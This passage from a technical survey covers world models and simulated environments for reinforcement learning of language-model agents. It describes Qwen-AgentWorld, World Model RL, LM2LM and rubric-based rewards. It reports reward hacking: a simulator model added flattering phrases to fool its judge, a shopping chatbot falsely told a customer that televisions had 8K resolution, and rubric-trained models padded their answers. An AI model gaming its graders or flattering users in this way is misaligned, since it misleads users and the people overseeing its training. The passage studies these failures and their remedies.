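TreeRL, an older method that also branches during training, performs about as well as GRPO on a single try and slightly worse over many. DATPO is better on both measures, especially over many tries. Some of its lead may come from a bonus for branches that differ in meaning, which GRPO could not use in the same form. Either way, GRPO's simple reward accounts for most of the improvement in single-try accuracy, and the tree adds one or two points.

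*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) reports only limited attempts to combine tree search with ongoing reinforcement learning for language models. Search is more common after training, when more computation is available for each question. *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (2026) describes the search budget at that stage as orders of magnitude larger than training allows. R1 leaves some room for improvement through such search, since the final model solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in one try but 90.0% at least once in 64 tries.

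### AlphaProof and exact feedback

The best case for search in training comes from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry problems, it scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Thomas Hubert and Julian Schrittwieser, who had both worked on MuZero, co-wrote the full account, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

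AlphaProof doesn't need a learned world model either, because Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of chess in AlphaZero. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately and, after a valid one, computes exactly what remains to be proved. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) contrasts this with reasoning in ordinary language, where correctness is difficult to verify. Because Lean can check proofs, AlphaProof can train on them, whereas DeepSeek had to leave them out of R1's training.

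Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. AlphaZero's algorithm trains a value network to judge usefulness, so AlphaProof is evidence that a value network can work for mathematical reasoning, at least in a formal language. Nature Asia reports that the researchers automatically translated 80 million statements into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. The Olympiad score alone doesn't show how much of the success came from the search and how much from this practice.

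### When the next state comes from outside

Once a language model can click on a website, run code or write to people, it no longer determines the next state alone. The model adds a command to the text, and then the website adds a reply that may be hard to predict. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simple version of this problem, in which the agent can't see the tree it is searching and has to work out its position from its observations so far.

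GRPO also becomes more resource-intensive, because it needs many attempts from the same starting point. For code, developers can copy the test environment and start again. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) does this with branching attempts at real software problems and uses step-by-step scores to abandon weak branches early. Including the abandoned branches in the GRPO group worked better than leaving them out, so process rewards can be useful here despite DeepSeek's experience. Developers can't restart attempts that involve real people in the same way, because they can't unsend an email or have a customer react to 16 versions of the same message as if each were the first.

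A reliable check may still be slow. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2% on a standard test of fixing software problems, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. The gap was much larger on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, where R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

In these settings a world model has something to predict, and it could replace some of the slow or irreversible attempts. Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, trains a language model to write the replies that a website or computer would give.

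## Qwen-AgentWorld: a language model that plays the environment

Suppose an agent working in a Linux terminal types `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`. Here `curl` requests data from a program on the same computer, and a Python tool prints the data neatly. But the program never started because it needs Node.js, which isn't installed, so `curl` fails. The `-s` option hides `curl`'s error message, so the Python tool gets empty input and the terminal shows only that tool's error: `Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)`.

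A real terminal arrives at this line by running the command. Qwen-AgentWorld, which the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in June 2026, can predict such an error by reasoning through the steps in text, without running anything. It is a language world model, meaning a language model that predicts in text what an environment would return after an action:

$$\hat o_{t+1}=f_\theta(c,\;o_{\le t},\;a_{\le t})$$

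Here the o's are the observations so far, the a's are the actions, and c is a prompt that gives details of the environment, such as the installed software and free disk space. The prompt can also specify what should happen. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it describes a computer with 2 GB of free space and specifies that a large Python package should download normally and then fail to unpack.

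People can read and edit these predictions, as Li and colleagues point out in their survey, and a language model agent can use them directly. Neither is generally true of latent states such as MuZero's.

### From Python traces to simulated web shops

Meta's Code World Model, released in September 2025, learned from running code, which is easy to record. *CWM* (2025) describes running 120 million Python functions and saving the local variables before and after each line. If x is 3 and the next line is `y = x * 2`, the model has to predict that y becomes 6. The model also learned from 3 million recordings of agents working on code repositories, including failed attempts. It has 32 billion parameters and solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, when it could write several solutions and submit the one it ranked highest. We can't tell from that score how much the predictions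 helped, because the model was also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on programming.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, November 2025) describes Simia, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini to play the environment without training it as a simulator. Given a description of the tools, one example session and the history so far, o4-mini made up each tool's reply and, at the end, judged whether the agent had completed the task. A 7-billion-parameter agent that practised office work this way solved 64.7% of test tasks involving two applications and 34.5% of those involving three. When it practised in the real test environment instead, it solved 60.8% and 28.6%. The researchers think the simulated feedback was more helpful. For example, where the real environment returned a fixed failure message, o4-mini could explain that an appointment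 overlapped with a lunch break.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) appeared in the same month and introduced DreamGym, which trains a simulator with 8 billion parameters on recorded sessions. The simulator looks up similar recorded steps before each prediction, and it predicts a cleaned-up list of a web page's contents instead of the page's full code. It also writes variations on the tasks that the agent solves about half the time. These tasks suit GRPO best because it needs groups of attempts with mixed results.

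On WebShop, a test of online shopping, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained only in DreamGym succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% after 80,000 steps in the original environment. Adding 5,000 real steps after the simulated practice raised the rate to 75.0%. Simulation therefore replaced most of the agent's real practice, although the simulator had to learn from real recordings.

### Seven environments and three stages of training

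Qwen-AgentWorld covers seven kinds of environment with one model: web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking language models to other software. It represents screens as text listing their buttons, fields and contents. It comes in two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

The Qwen team collected more than 10 million trajectories, or recorded sequences of actions and results. Some came from computers and phones that the team ran for this purpose, others from public recordings of terminal sessions and tool use, and the rest from the development of earlier Qwen models. Training has three stages:

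1. **Continued pretraining.** The model learns to predict recorded results directly, without reasoning first. It also reads specialised texts on subjects such as law and medicine, because simulating a hospital's information system takes medical knowledge. Many tool replies mostly repeat the request, so training uses only 5% to 10% of the text in those replies.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to reason before it predicts. A general-purpose model writes three attempts at each example, and a judge model picks the best one or discards all three. This left 7,094 examples.
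3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes predictions and gets rewards for their accuracy. The team had about 92,000 trajectories for this stage and used only one step from each. When it used several steps from the same trajectory, training soon collapsed.

Some of what the model learns in the third stage carries over between environments. In a separate experiment, the team trained an ordinary Qwen checkpoint with this reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. Its prediction score rose by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.5 for software engineering and 11.8 for search. The team takes this as a sign that the model learned general facts about how environments respond, such as how one error leads to another.

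### Scoring a predicted screen

DeepSeek could reward R1 by comparing its final answer with the correct one, but a predicted terminal screen is harder to score because two correct screens can show different times or process numbers. Most of the reward therefore comes from a judge model, which compares the prediction with the real result and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of five criteria: format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and overall quality. The average is multiplied by five to give the reward. The contents of a file the agent has just written must match exactly, while a process number only has to be plausible.

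Some examples also come with a program that checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25 points. The team combines the judge's scores with these checks in a ratio of nine to one.

The model learned to exploit the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The programmed checks counteract this because such praise doesn't affect them. The team also hid the model's reasoning from the judge and told it to give no credit for praise where an exact match is required.

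An alternative was to ask a judge whether the prediction could have come from a real environment, but this hardly worked. When a prediction was nearly identical to the real result, the judge had no sound basis for choosing between them, so its verdict added only noise.

### A narrow lead on the developer's own test

The Qwen team also built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, from recordings of five strong agents attempting tasks from nine existing tests. It has 2,170 steps to predict. GPT-5.2 scores each prediction on the same five criteria, and the team converts the scores to a 0–100 scale. The last column of the table comes from separate tests, which rely mainly on programmed checks.

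| Model | Overall | Search | Terminal | Software engineering | Programmed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion | 58.71 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | 67.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 72.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 | 70.72 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion | 56.39 | 36.69 | 53.96 | 65.63 | 57.28 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 54.74 | 30.81 | 55.30 | 64.44 | 60.04 |
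| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 47.73 | 25.98 | 46.13 | 47.58 | 48.21 |

Qwen-AgentWorld leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point on a test that its own developer built. It was also trained to do well on those five criteria, an advantage GPT-5.4 presumably didn't have. On the programmed checks, GPT-5.4 is almost six points ahead. The text of *Qwen-AgentWorld* ranks the larger model second on these checks, but the paper's table shows Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of it too.

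The comparison with Qwen3.5, the model before world-model training, is more informative. That training raised the overall score by 4 points for the larger model and almost 9 for the smaller one. On the programmed checks, the gains were about 7 and 9 points.

No model scored above 37.82 on search. A terminal's output mostly follows from the commands and files the model has already seen, but search results depend on what is on the web that day. This makes search poorly suited to imitation, and the Qwen team used a different approach to train search agents.

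### Practice on simulated computers and tools

The team's first agent-training experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for jobs such as sorting email, scheduling and managing files. Qwen-AgentWorld had not seen OpenClaw in training. The team extracted the user's request and the state of the computer from each of a small number of real sessions, then created 4,000 simulated workflows by varying the files and accounts, rewording the requests and combining them into longer jobs. Each workflow had a list of success conditions that determined the reward.

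A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent practised on these workflows for up to 50 turns each, with the larger Qwen-AgentWorld writing the computer's replies. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, an outside test, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on Qwen's own QwenClawBench. When the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus wrote the replies instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain depended on the better simulator. None of the agents practised on real OpenClaw workflows, so the experiment doesn't compare simulated practice with real practice.

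The second experiment used tools such as databases, code repositories and the note-taking service Notion. The team tested agents on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and MCPMark, which has 127 tasks.

| Practice | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulated tools | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulated tools with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Simulation without control instructions did not help on Tool Decathlon. The team attributes this to the simulator having too little information to reply faithfully. For example, if an agent asks a database for overdue orders, the simulator has to invent the orders and keep every later reply consistent with them. If it contradicts them, the agent can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to its choices.

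The control instructions described how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state the task required. They could make a tool fail occasionally, return a long list one page at a time, or complete only part of a batch of operations. The agent therefore faced more difficulties than usual in a better-specified environment. The experiment doesn't show which of these two differences mattered more.

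The Tool Decathlon changes are also smaller than they look, because the test has only 108 tasks. The agent solved one fewer task without control instructions and four more with them. The 12-point gain on MCPMark is less likely to be due to chance.

### Search engines for worlds that don't exist

For search agents, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds. Each has a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029 with real brands and made-up models. A program queries the database to get an answer, and a language model then writes a question with that answer. When the agent searches, Qwen-AgentWorld writes results and web pages that fit the database. In a world where 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, it can produce population records and news articles about them.

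The test, WideSearch, has 200 tasks in which the agent fills in a table with facts about the real world from the web. The main score, F1 by item, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it found. After practice in the fictional worlds, the 35-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and a 397-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

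The team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine, which brought it to 45.6, a lower score than with the simulated one. The difference may not be due to the simulation itself, because the two agents faced different tasks. The team instructed Qwen-AgentWorld to write snippets, the short extracts under each search result, that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open the page to get the answer. The live search engine's snippets often gave enough information on their own.

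Both agents started out opening about 2.5 pages per task. The agent in the fictional worlds increased this to 4, while the one with live search cut it to 1.5. WideSearch tasks require complete tables, so reading whole pages probably helps.

The training questions must have differed too, because a live search engine can't find invented facts. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so it doesn't show which agent would have done better with more training. It is evidence that withholding answers is good training for WideSearch, but it doesn't isolate the effect of simulation. Someone could shorten a real search engine's snippets without any world model and see whether the difference disappears. Simia's advantage over real office software may also come from something other than simulation itself, since its agent got more detailed error messages.

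In simulation, a developer can still change an environment's behaviour by editing a paragraph of instructions, even when another company owns the real service.

### Why invented facts can be safer

A simulator that imitates a search engine will sometimes make up false claims about real things. For example, it might generate a result that lists 4,000 employees for a real company that has 9,000. If the training task treats 4,000 as correct, the agent gets a reward for repeating that number and may keep repeating it after training. These errors become harder to notice as the imitation improves.

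In a fictional world, the agent learns to search among facts that have no real counterpart. It is less likely to confuse an invented fact, such as the population of a Mars settlement in 2030, with something it should know about the present. It also can't earn the reward by recalling an answer instead of searching for it, because the developers have just invented the facts.

The separation isn't perfect, since the 2029 smartphone ranking uses real brands. The Qwen team checks that the invented facts can't be found by searching and that they follow realistic patterns, such as plausible prices. The WideSearch results show that the search skills carry over to the real web, but they don't measure how many false beliefs the agent picked up compared with one trained on imitations of real search results.

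### Learning to predict before acting

The Qwen team also used prediction to train the agent itself. It trained an internal 35-billion-parameter checkpoint with reinforcement learning to predict an environment's next reply. The checkpoint made one prediction at a time and used no tools during this training. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
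| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software problems) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

One task from Terminal-Bench shows how prediction could help. The agent has to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejects the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that a new delivery route would fix this and tried one route after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would check whether the recipient exists before looking at any route. It added the address to the server's list of recipients and solved the task.

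This is a single chosen example, and the table has no control group like the mismatched and coin-flip copies in Che and colleagues' experiment.

Two other results in *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggest that part of the gain is general. On WideSearch, prediction training took the agent to 46.2 without a single search, about the same as the 45.6 it reached by practising with a live search engine. On Claw-Eval, prediction training raised the internal checkpoint to roughly the 65.4 that the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size scores without world-model training. Still, the Qwen team cites a similar method from other researchers, ECHO (2026), which roughly doubled an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by making it predict the terminal's output during ordinary reinforcement learning.

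### What developers have disclosed about simulated tools

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had disclosed its use of simulation a year before Qwen-AgentWorld. Its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Before that stage, the company generated examples of tool use in simulated and real environments. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the report, attributes the speed and scale of this generation to a tool simulator.

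According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the reports on Qwen3, LongCat, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 also describe agent training that relies mainly on synthetic data. The developers released neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it. "Synthetic" can mean that a language model made up the replies, or that it wrote a program that produces them by applying the same rules each time.

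*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a separate family of open-source models, describes both methods. In one, a language model designs a database and writes Python tools for it, and the tools actually run when the agent calls them. In the other, the developers start from a public registry of MCP tools and keep those that return real data when tested. A language model then imitates the tools while the agent works on tasks based on real occupations. The resulting sessions became training data for the models.

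The clearest published figure for simulated data alone comes from the Korean company Upstage. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 60 on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer service with tools, after training only on simulated sessions and without reinforcement learning. The passage does not compare this result with training on the same amount of real data.

Researchers have also tried to make the simulators smaller and more varied. *GTM* (2025) trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate tools during an agent's training, then tests the agent on the real tools. For search tasks, this simulator writes its replies from the known correct answer, so the method wouldn't work for a question nobody has answered. *SynthTools* (2025) offers 73,883 invented tools that passed a check on whether a language model could imitate them reliably. Training on them improved Qwen3 models'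 results on several tests, including some with real services.

An ordinary language model may not be the right kind of simulator, because it writes from left to right, while the parts of a reply often depend on each other in both directions. In a delivery record, for instance, the arrival date may determine which depot and fee appear above it. A more recent paper, *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026), uses models that start with a blanked-out reply and fill in the words in any order. With 8 billion parameters, these models consistently outperformed ordinary language models of up to 35 billion at simulating environments. Small agents that practised with them improved by up to 47 percentage points on tests from environments the simulators had not been trained on.

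All these simulators supply an environment's replies. In some tasks, the replies take little time or compute but the final score takes a lot, as when an agent writes a program in minutes and the program then has to train for hours. A world model can be useful for these tasks even if it predicts only the score.

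## World Model RL: predicting rewards that are costly to check

World Model RL trains agents that do machine-learning research by writing programs that train models. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues from the University of Illinois and Amazon published the method in August 2026 in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. A language model predicts most of the programs' scores, so most of the programs never run.

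The tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. One task is to label online comments for six kinds of toxic language. An entry's score is the percentile it would reach on the competition's real leaderboard, from 0 to 1.

### Text can be batched, experiments can't

A GPU can write many answers at once because a single pass through the language model serves a whole batch, so one more answer adds little computation. Programs can't be batched this way. Each needs its own isolated environment, where it loads the data and trains on a GPU for up to 20 minutes, so doubling the number of attempts doubles the machine time. Yang and colleagues use GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, with eight groups of eight attempts per training step and up to four rounds of writing and running code per attempt.

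Instead of running the program, World Model RL uses a frozen copy of the agent's starting model to predict, as text, what the run would return, including the score. The copy bases this prediction on the task and the program. Because the predictor is no stronger than the agent was at the start, the agent can't simply be learning from a better model.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than the predictors in World Model RL, could predict the recorded results of real experiments. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and 0 when it is unrelated to the real order. The model averaged 0.51 over five research settings without any past results, and 0.77 with earlier results from the same setting in its prompt. In one setting, making the model reason as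 long as possible raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results raised it to 0.89. The predictors in World Model RL have 4 or 9 billion parameters and see no past results, so their scores are probably less accurate.

### Bias and noise

Yang and colleagues split each predicted score into three parts:

$$\hat r(\tau)=r(\tau)+b(\tau)+\xi(\tau)$$

Here r is the true score of attempt τ, b is the bias and ξ is the noise. The bias is the error that remains after averaging many predictions for the same attempt. Suppose a program's true score is 0.4 and its predictions average 0.55. The bias is then 0.15, and a single prediction of 0.5 contains noise of −0.05. Bias keeps pushing training in the same direction, unlike noise, whose direction varies.

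Some bias in the predicted rewards is harmless, because GRPO only compares attempts within a group. To compute the advantage, World Model RL subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation as DeepSeek does. The table shows four programs for the same task.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
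| Advantage | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| All overrated by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Advantage | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Only program 1 overrated, by 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.025 | +0.175 |

Adding 0.1 to every score changes nothing. Overrating only the worst program makes training encourage it and discourage the second best.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far training with predicted scores can fall short:

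$$J^{*}-\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)]\;\le\;\left(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{4}\right)^{T}\Delta_0+\frac{32M^2}{\mu}B^2+\frac{4L\eta}{\mu}V$$

J is the agent's average true score, J* is the best it could reach, and T is the number of training steps. Δ₀ is the gap at the start, η is the learning rate, and B is the largest bias. V is the variance of the training signal from a predicted group, and V grows with the noise. M, L and μ are constants that describe the problem. More training shrinks the first term, and a lower learning rate shrinks the last. The middle term contains neither T nor η, so neither change reduces it.

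This is an upper limit, so bias may do less damage. For example, overrating everything by 0.1 gives B = 0.1 but does no damage. The proof also assumes that training can't get stuck below the best score, which may not hold for a language model.

### Real runs for a tenth of the groups

World Model RL still runs the programs in about 10% of the groups to estimate the errors. Each of these programs has both a predicted and a real score, and the method uses these pairs to make two corrections.

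The first, Online Debiasing, fits a function that turns predicted scores into real ones. The function can have any shape as long as it never decreases, so a higher prediction can't get a lower corrected score. This works well when the predictor only distorts the scale. If it gives the four programs 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, the function can map these back to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

It can't correct the last case in the table. Program 1 has a prediction of 0.7 and program 3 has 0.6, so no function of this kind can put program 1 below program 3. If these four programs were the only data, the best fit would give programs 1, 2 and 3 a score of 0.4 and program 4 a score of 0.8. Program 1 would lose its undeserved advantage, but training would not favour the two better programs over it. In practice the function is fitted to at least 200 pairs, so one rare misjudgement would barely affect it, and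 program 1 would keep most of its advantage.

Yang and colleagues also prove that with their corrections the bias term shrinks towards zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the bias depends only on the true score and never reverses the ranking of two programs. A program that looks professional but contains a fatal bug can easily break this assumption.

The second correction, Inverse-Variance Denoising, gives the groups with real scores more weight:

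$$w=1+\frac{e^2}{e_0^2}$$

Here e² is the current mean squared difference between corrected and real scores, and e₀² is its value at the end of a warm-up period. The weight is therefore 2 when the warm-up ends, and it rises if the predictions get worse. Yang and colleagues say that when a task's outcomes are unpredictable, the method falls back towards ordinary training on real runs. The shift is only partial, because they cap the weight at 4. At that cap, with one real group out of eight, the real runs carry 4/11 of the total weight, or 36%.

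### A third of the computation

The agents trained on 45 competitions from MLE-Dojo. Yang and colleagues tested them on 14 other MLE-Dojo competitions and on 60 tasks from another benchmark, DSBench. Scores are average leaderboard percentiles.

| Training | GPU-hours, 4B / 9B | MLE-Dojo, 4B | MLE-Dojo, 9B | DSBench, 4B | DSBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | 9.6 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
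| Real runs only | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | – | 13.5 | 16.8 | 25.3 | 29.5 |
| Both, with denoising | – | 14.9 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 31.2 |
| Both, with debiasing | – | 15.7 | 19.4 | 28.1 | 31.7 |
| World Model RL (both corrections) | 286 / 349 | 16.4 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

World Model RL needed 3.1 and 3.4 times less computation than training on real runs, and its agents scored higher. The 9-billion-parameter agent also narrowly beat Nemotron, an off-the-shelf 120-billion-parameter model that scored 20.5 and 31.7. The theory gives no reason why training on predicted scores should beat training on real ones, and the smaller agent's lead on MLE-Dojo is only 1.2 points, so it is safer to conclude that the method matches real training with about a third of the computation.

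Training on raw predictions alone achieved about 70% of the gain from training on real rewards on MLE-Dojo. Debiasing helped more than denoising in every column, so an order-preserving function must be able to reduce a good part of the predictor's error.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm. A vision model called Robometer estimated the robot's progress from eight frames of each attempt, and the simulator checked at the end whether the task had succeeded. The success rate was 37.4% before reinforcement learning, 38.3% after training on the simulator's checks, 39.2% with Robometer's estimates and 41.2% with World Model RL. Robometer is a reward model rather than a world model because it scores what has already happened, so the attempts still have to be run.

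A predictor trained for the job could be much more accurate. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the output of about 497,000 programs. For new programs from the competitions it had trained on, it predicted the terminal output correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best model that was only prompted. They use the predictor to help a finished agent choose between programs, and they run a program when the predictor's confidence is low.

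### LM2LM: giving the predictor real results

LM2LM, an October 2026 system from Penn State, Amazon and other partners, updates the predictor's knowledge instead of adjusting its scores afterwards. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how small language models are trained, such as a different optimizer. Testing one proposal can take 45 GPU-hours, and they estimate that a training run with 25,600 such tests would cost over $16 million.

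The predictor is GPT-6 Sol, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At each of three points during training, Lin and colleagues run the 31 to 38 proposals that the predictor currently rates highest and add the results to the prompt, bringing the total to 200 real runs. A new result can lower the score of one kind of proposal without changing the others, so it can change how the proposals rank, which World Model RL's function can't do.

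For example, the initial predictor gave a reward of about +1 to one change to NanoChat, a small open-source language model, but the change's real reward was −1.46. When the predictor's records stayed fixed, the share of NanoChat proposals containing this change rose from 30% to 79%. In LM2LM, the first update included seven proposals with the change, five of which had made the model worse. The predicted reward then fell to −1.66, and the share of proposals containing the change dropped to 8%.

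The fixed predictor became less accurate overall as the proposals changed. Given two proposals for the same task, it picked the better one 72% of the time early in training but 37% at the end, which is worse than guessing. A predictor that was updated during training was still right 61% of the time at the end. The fixed predictor's decline is reward over-optimization, in which training finds proposals that the predictor overrates and makes them more common.

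On tasks held out from training, LM2LM's proposals for ordinary language models reduced the loss by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte, or 1.3%. GPT-6 Sol's proposals reduced it by 0.0065, and those of the untrained 27-billion-parameter model increased it by 0.0079. Collecting the data for LM2LM cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 needed to collect 300 real results for GPT-6 Sol's prompt, but reinforcement learning brought LM2LM's total cost to $56,100.

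The choice of which proposals to run also matters. When Lin and colleagues chose them at random, the gain fell to 0.0108. One randomly chosen change happened to help on its training task, so the predictor began to reward it. That change later made up 53% of the proposals for one family of held-out models, where it did harm. The predictor can therefore generalize wrongly even from a real experimental result. Lin and colleagues did not test World Model RL on the same tasks, so there is no direct comparison.

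### When there is no true score

Both systems depend on a true score that someone can get from an expensive run. Many useful tasks have no such score. Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. A world model might predict the next few years on each path, including income, hours and the chance that the company fails. Something still has to judge which life is better for this person, and no experiment can give the right answer.

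Predicting the consequences of advice can still improve how it is judged. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. When an evaluator rated each conversation as soon as it ended, the chatbot learned to please. For example, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had 8K resolution, though neither did. In the other version, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator considered that outcome when rating the advice.

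Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once people learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The share who regretted their purchase was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

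Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't influence the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting what it says. But shopping is an easy case because a list of product features shows whether a television has 8K resolution, and the person with the job offer has no such list.

### Reward models and rubrics

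The usual substitute for a true score is a reward model trained on human choices. People see two answers and pick the better one, and the model learns a score R that predicts their choice:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Developers can collect more choices during training and use them to correct the model, much as LM2LM does with experiments. This fixes errors in predicting what people will choose, but it doesn't help when people choose badly, as the shoppers did in their first ratings.

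A rubric makes the standard explicit. It lists criteria for a particular question, each with a weight, and a language model checks which ones the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rubrics as a middle ground between programmed checks and a single overall score, and lists healthcare and scientific reasoning among their uses. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

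$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for advising the person to ask a pharmacist and 2 for naming a safer painkiller. An answer that does the first two gets 0.8. It still gets 0.8 if it also contains a false statement that no criterion covers.

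### Higher scores for worse answers

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in reward models in 2023, treating a more trusted reward model's scores as the true reward. As training kept raising the learned reward, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recounts. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists later remedies, such as combining several reward models. DeepSeek limited its use of a preference model in R1's training to avoid the same problem.

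The most detailed evidence on rubrics comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. Three frontier models then checked the grades. On medical questions with the weak grader, all three rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion or only touched on its topic.

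*MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a grader may still credit an answer after the relevant passage has been deleted. It also reports that removing one such wrong credit in a group comparison can turn a positive advantage negative, as in the example of the overrated program.

A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors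 or unwanted content, so a model could raise its score by writing more. This explanation rests on correlations, and the judgments made without the rubric also came from language models, so they aren't a true measure of quality either.

*RubricArmor* tries to repair such gaps before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* hides random criteria at each step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the trained model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time the three judges' scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. With the strong grader, it kept rising until training ended, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the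 untrained model.

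## What planning does with a model's errors

A world model can predict a good outcome for a bad action, much as a rubric can give a bad answer a high score. Planning makes these prediction errors more harmful because it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome.

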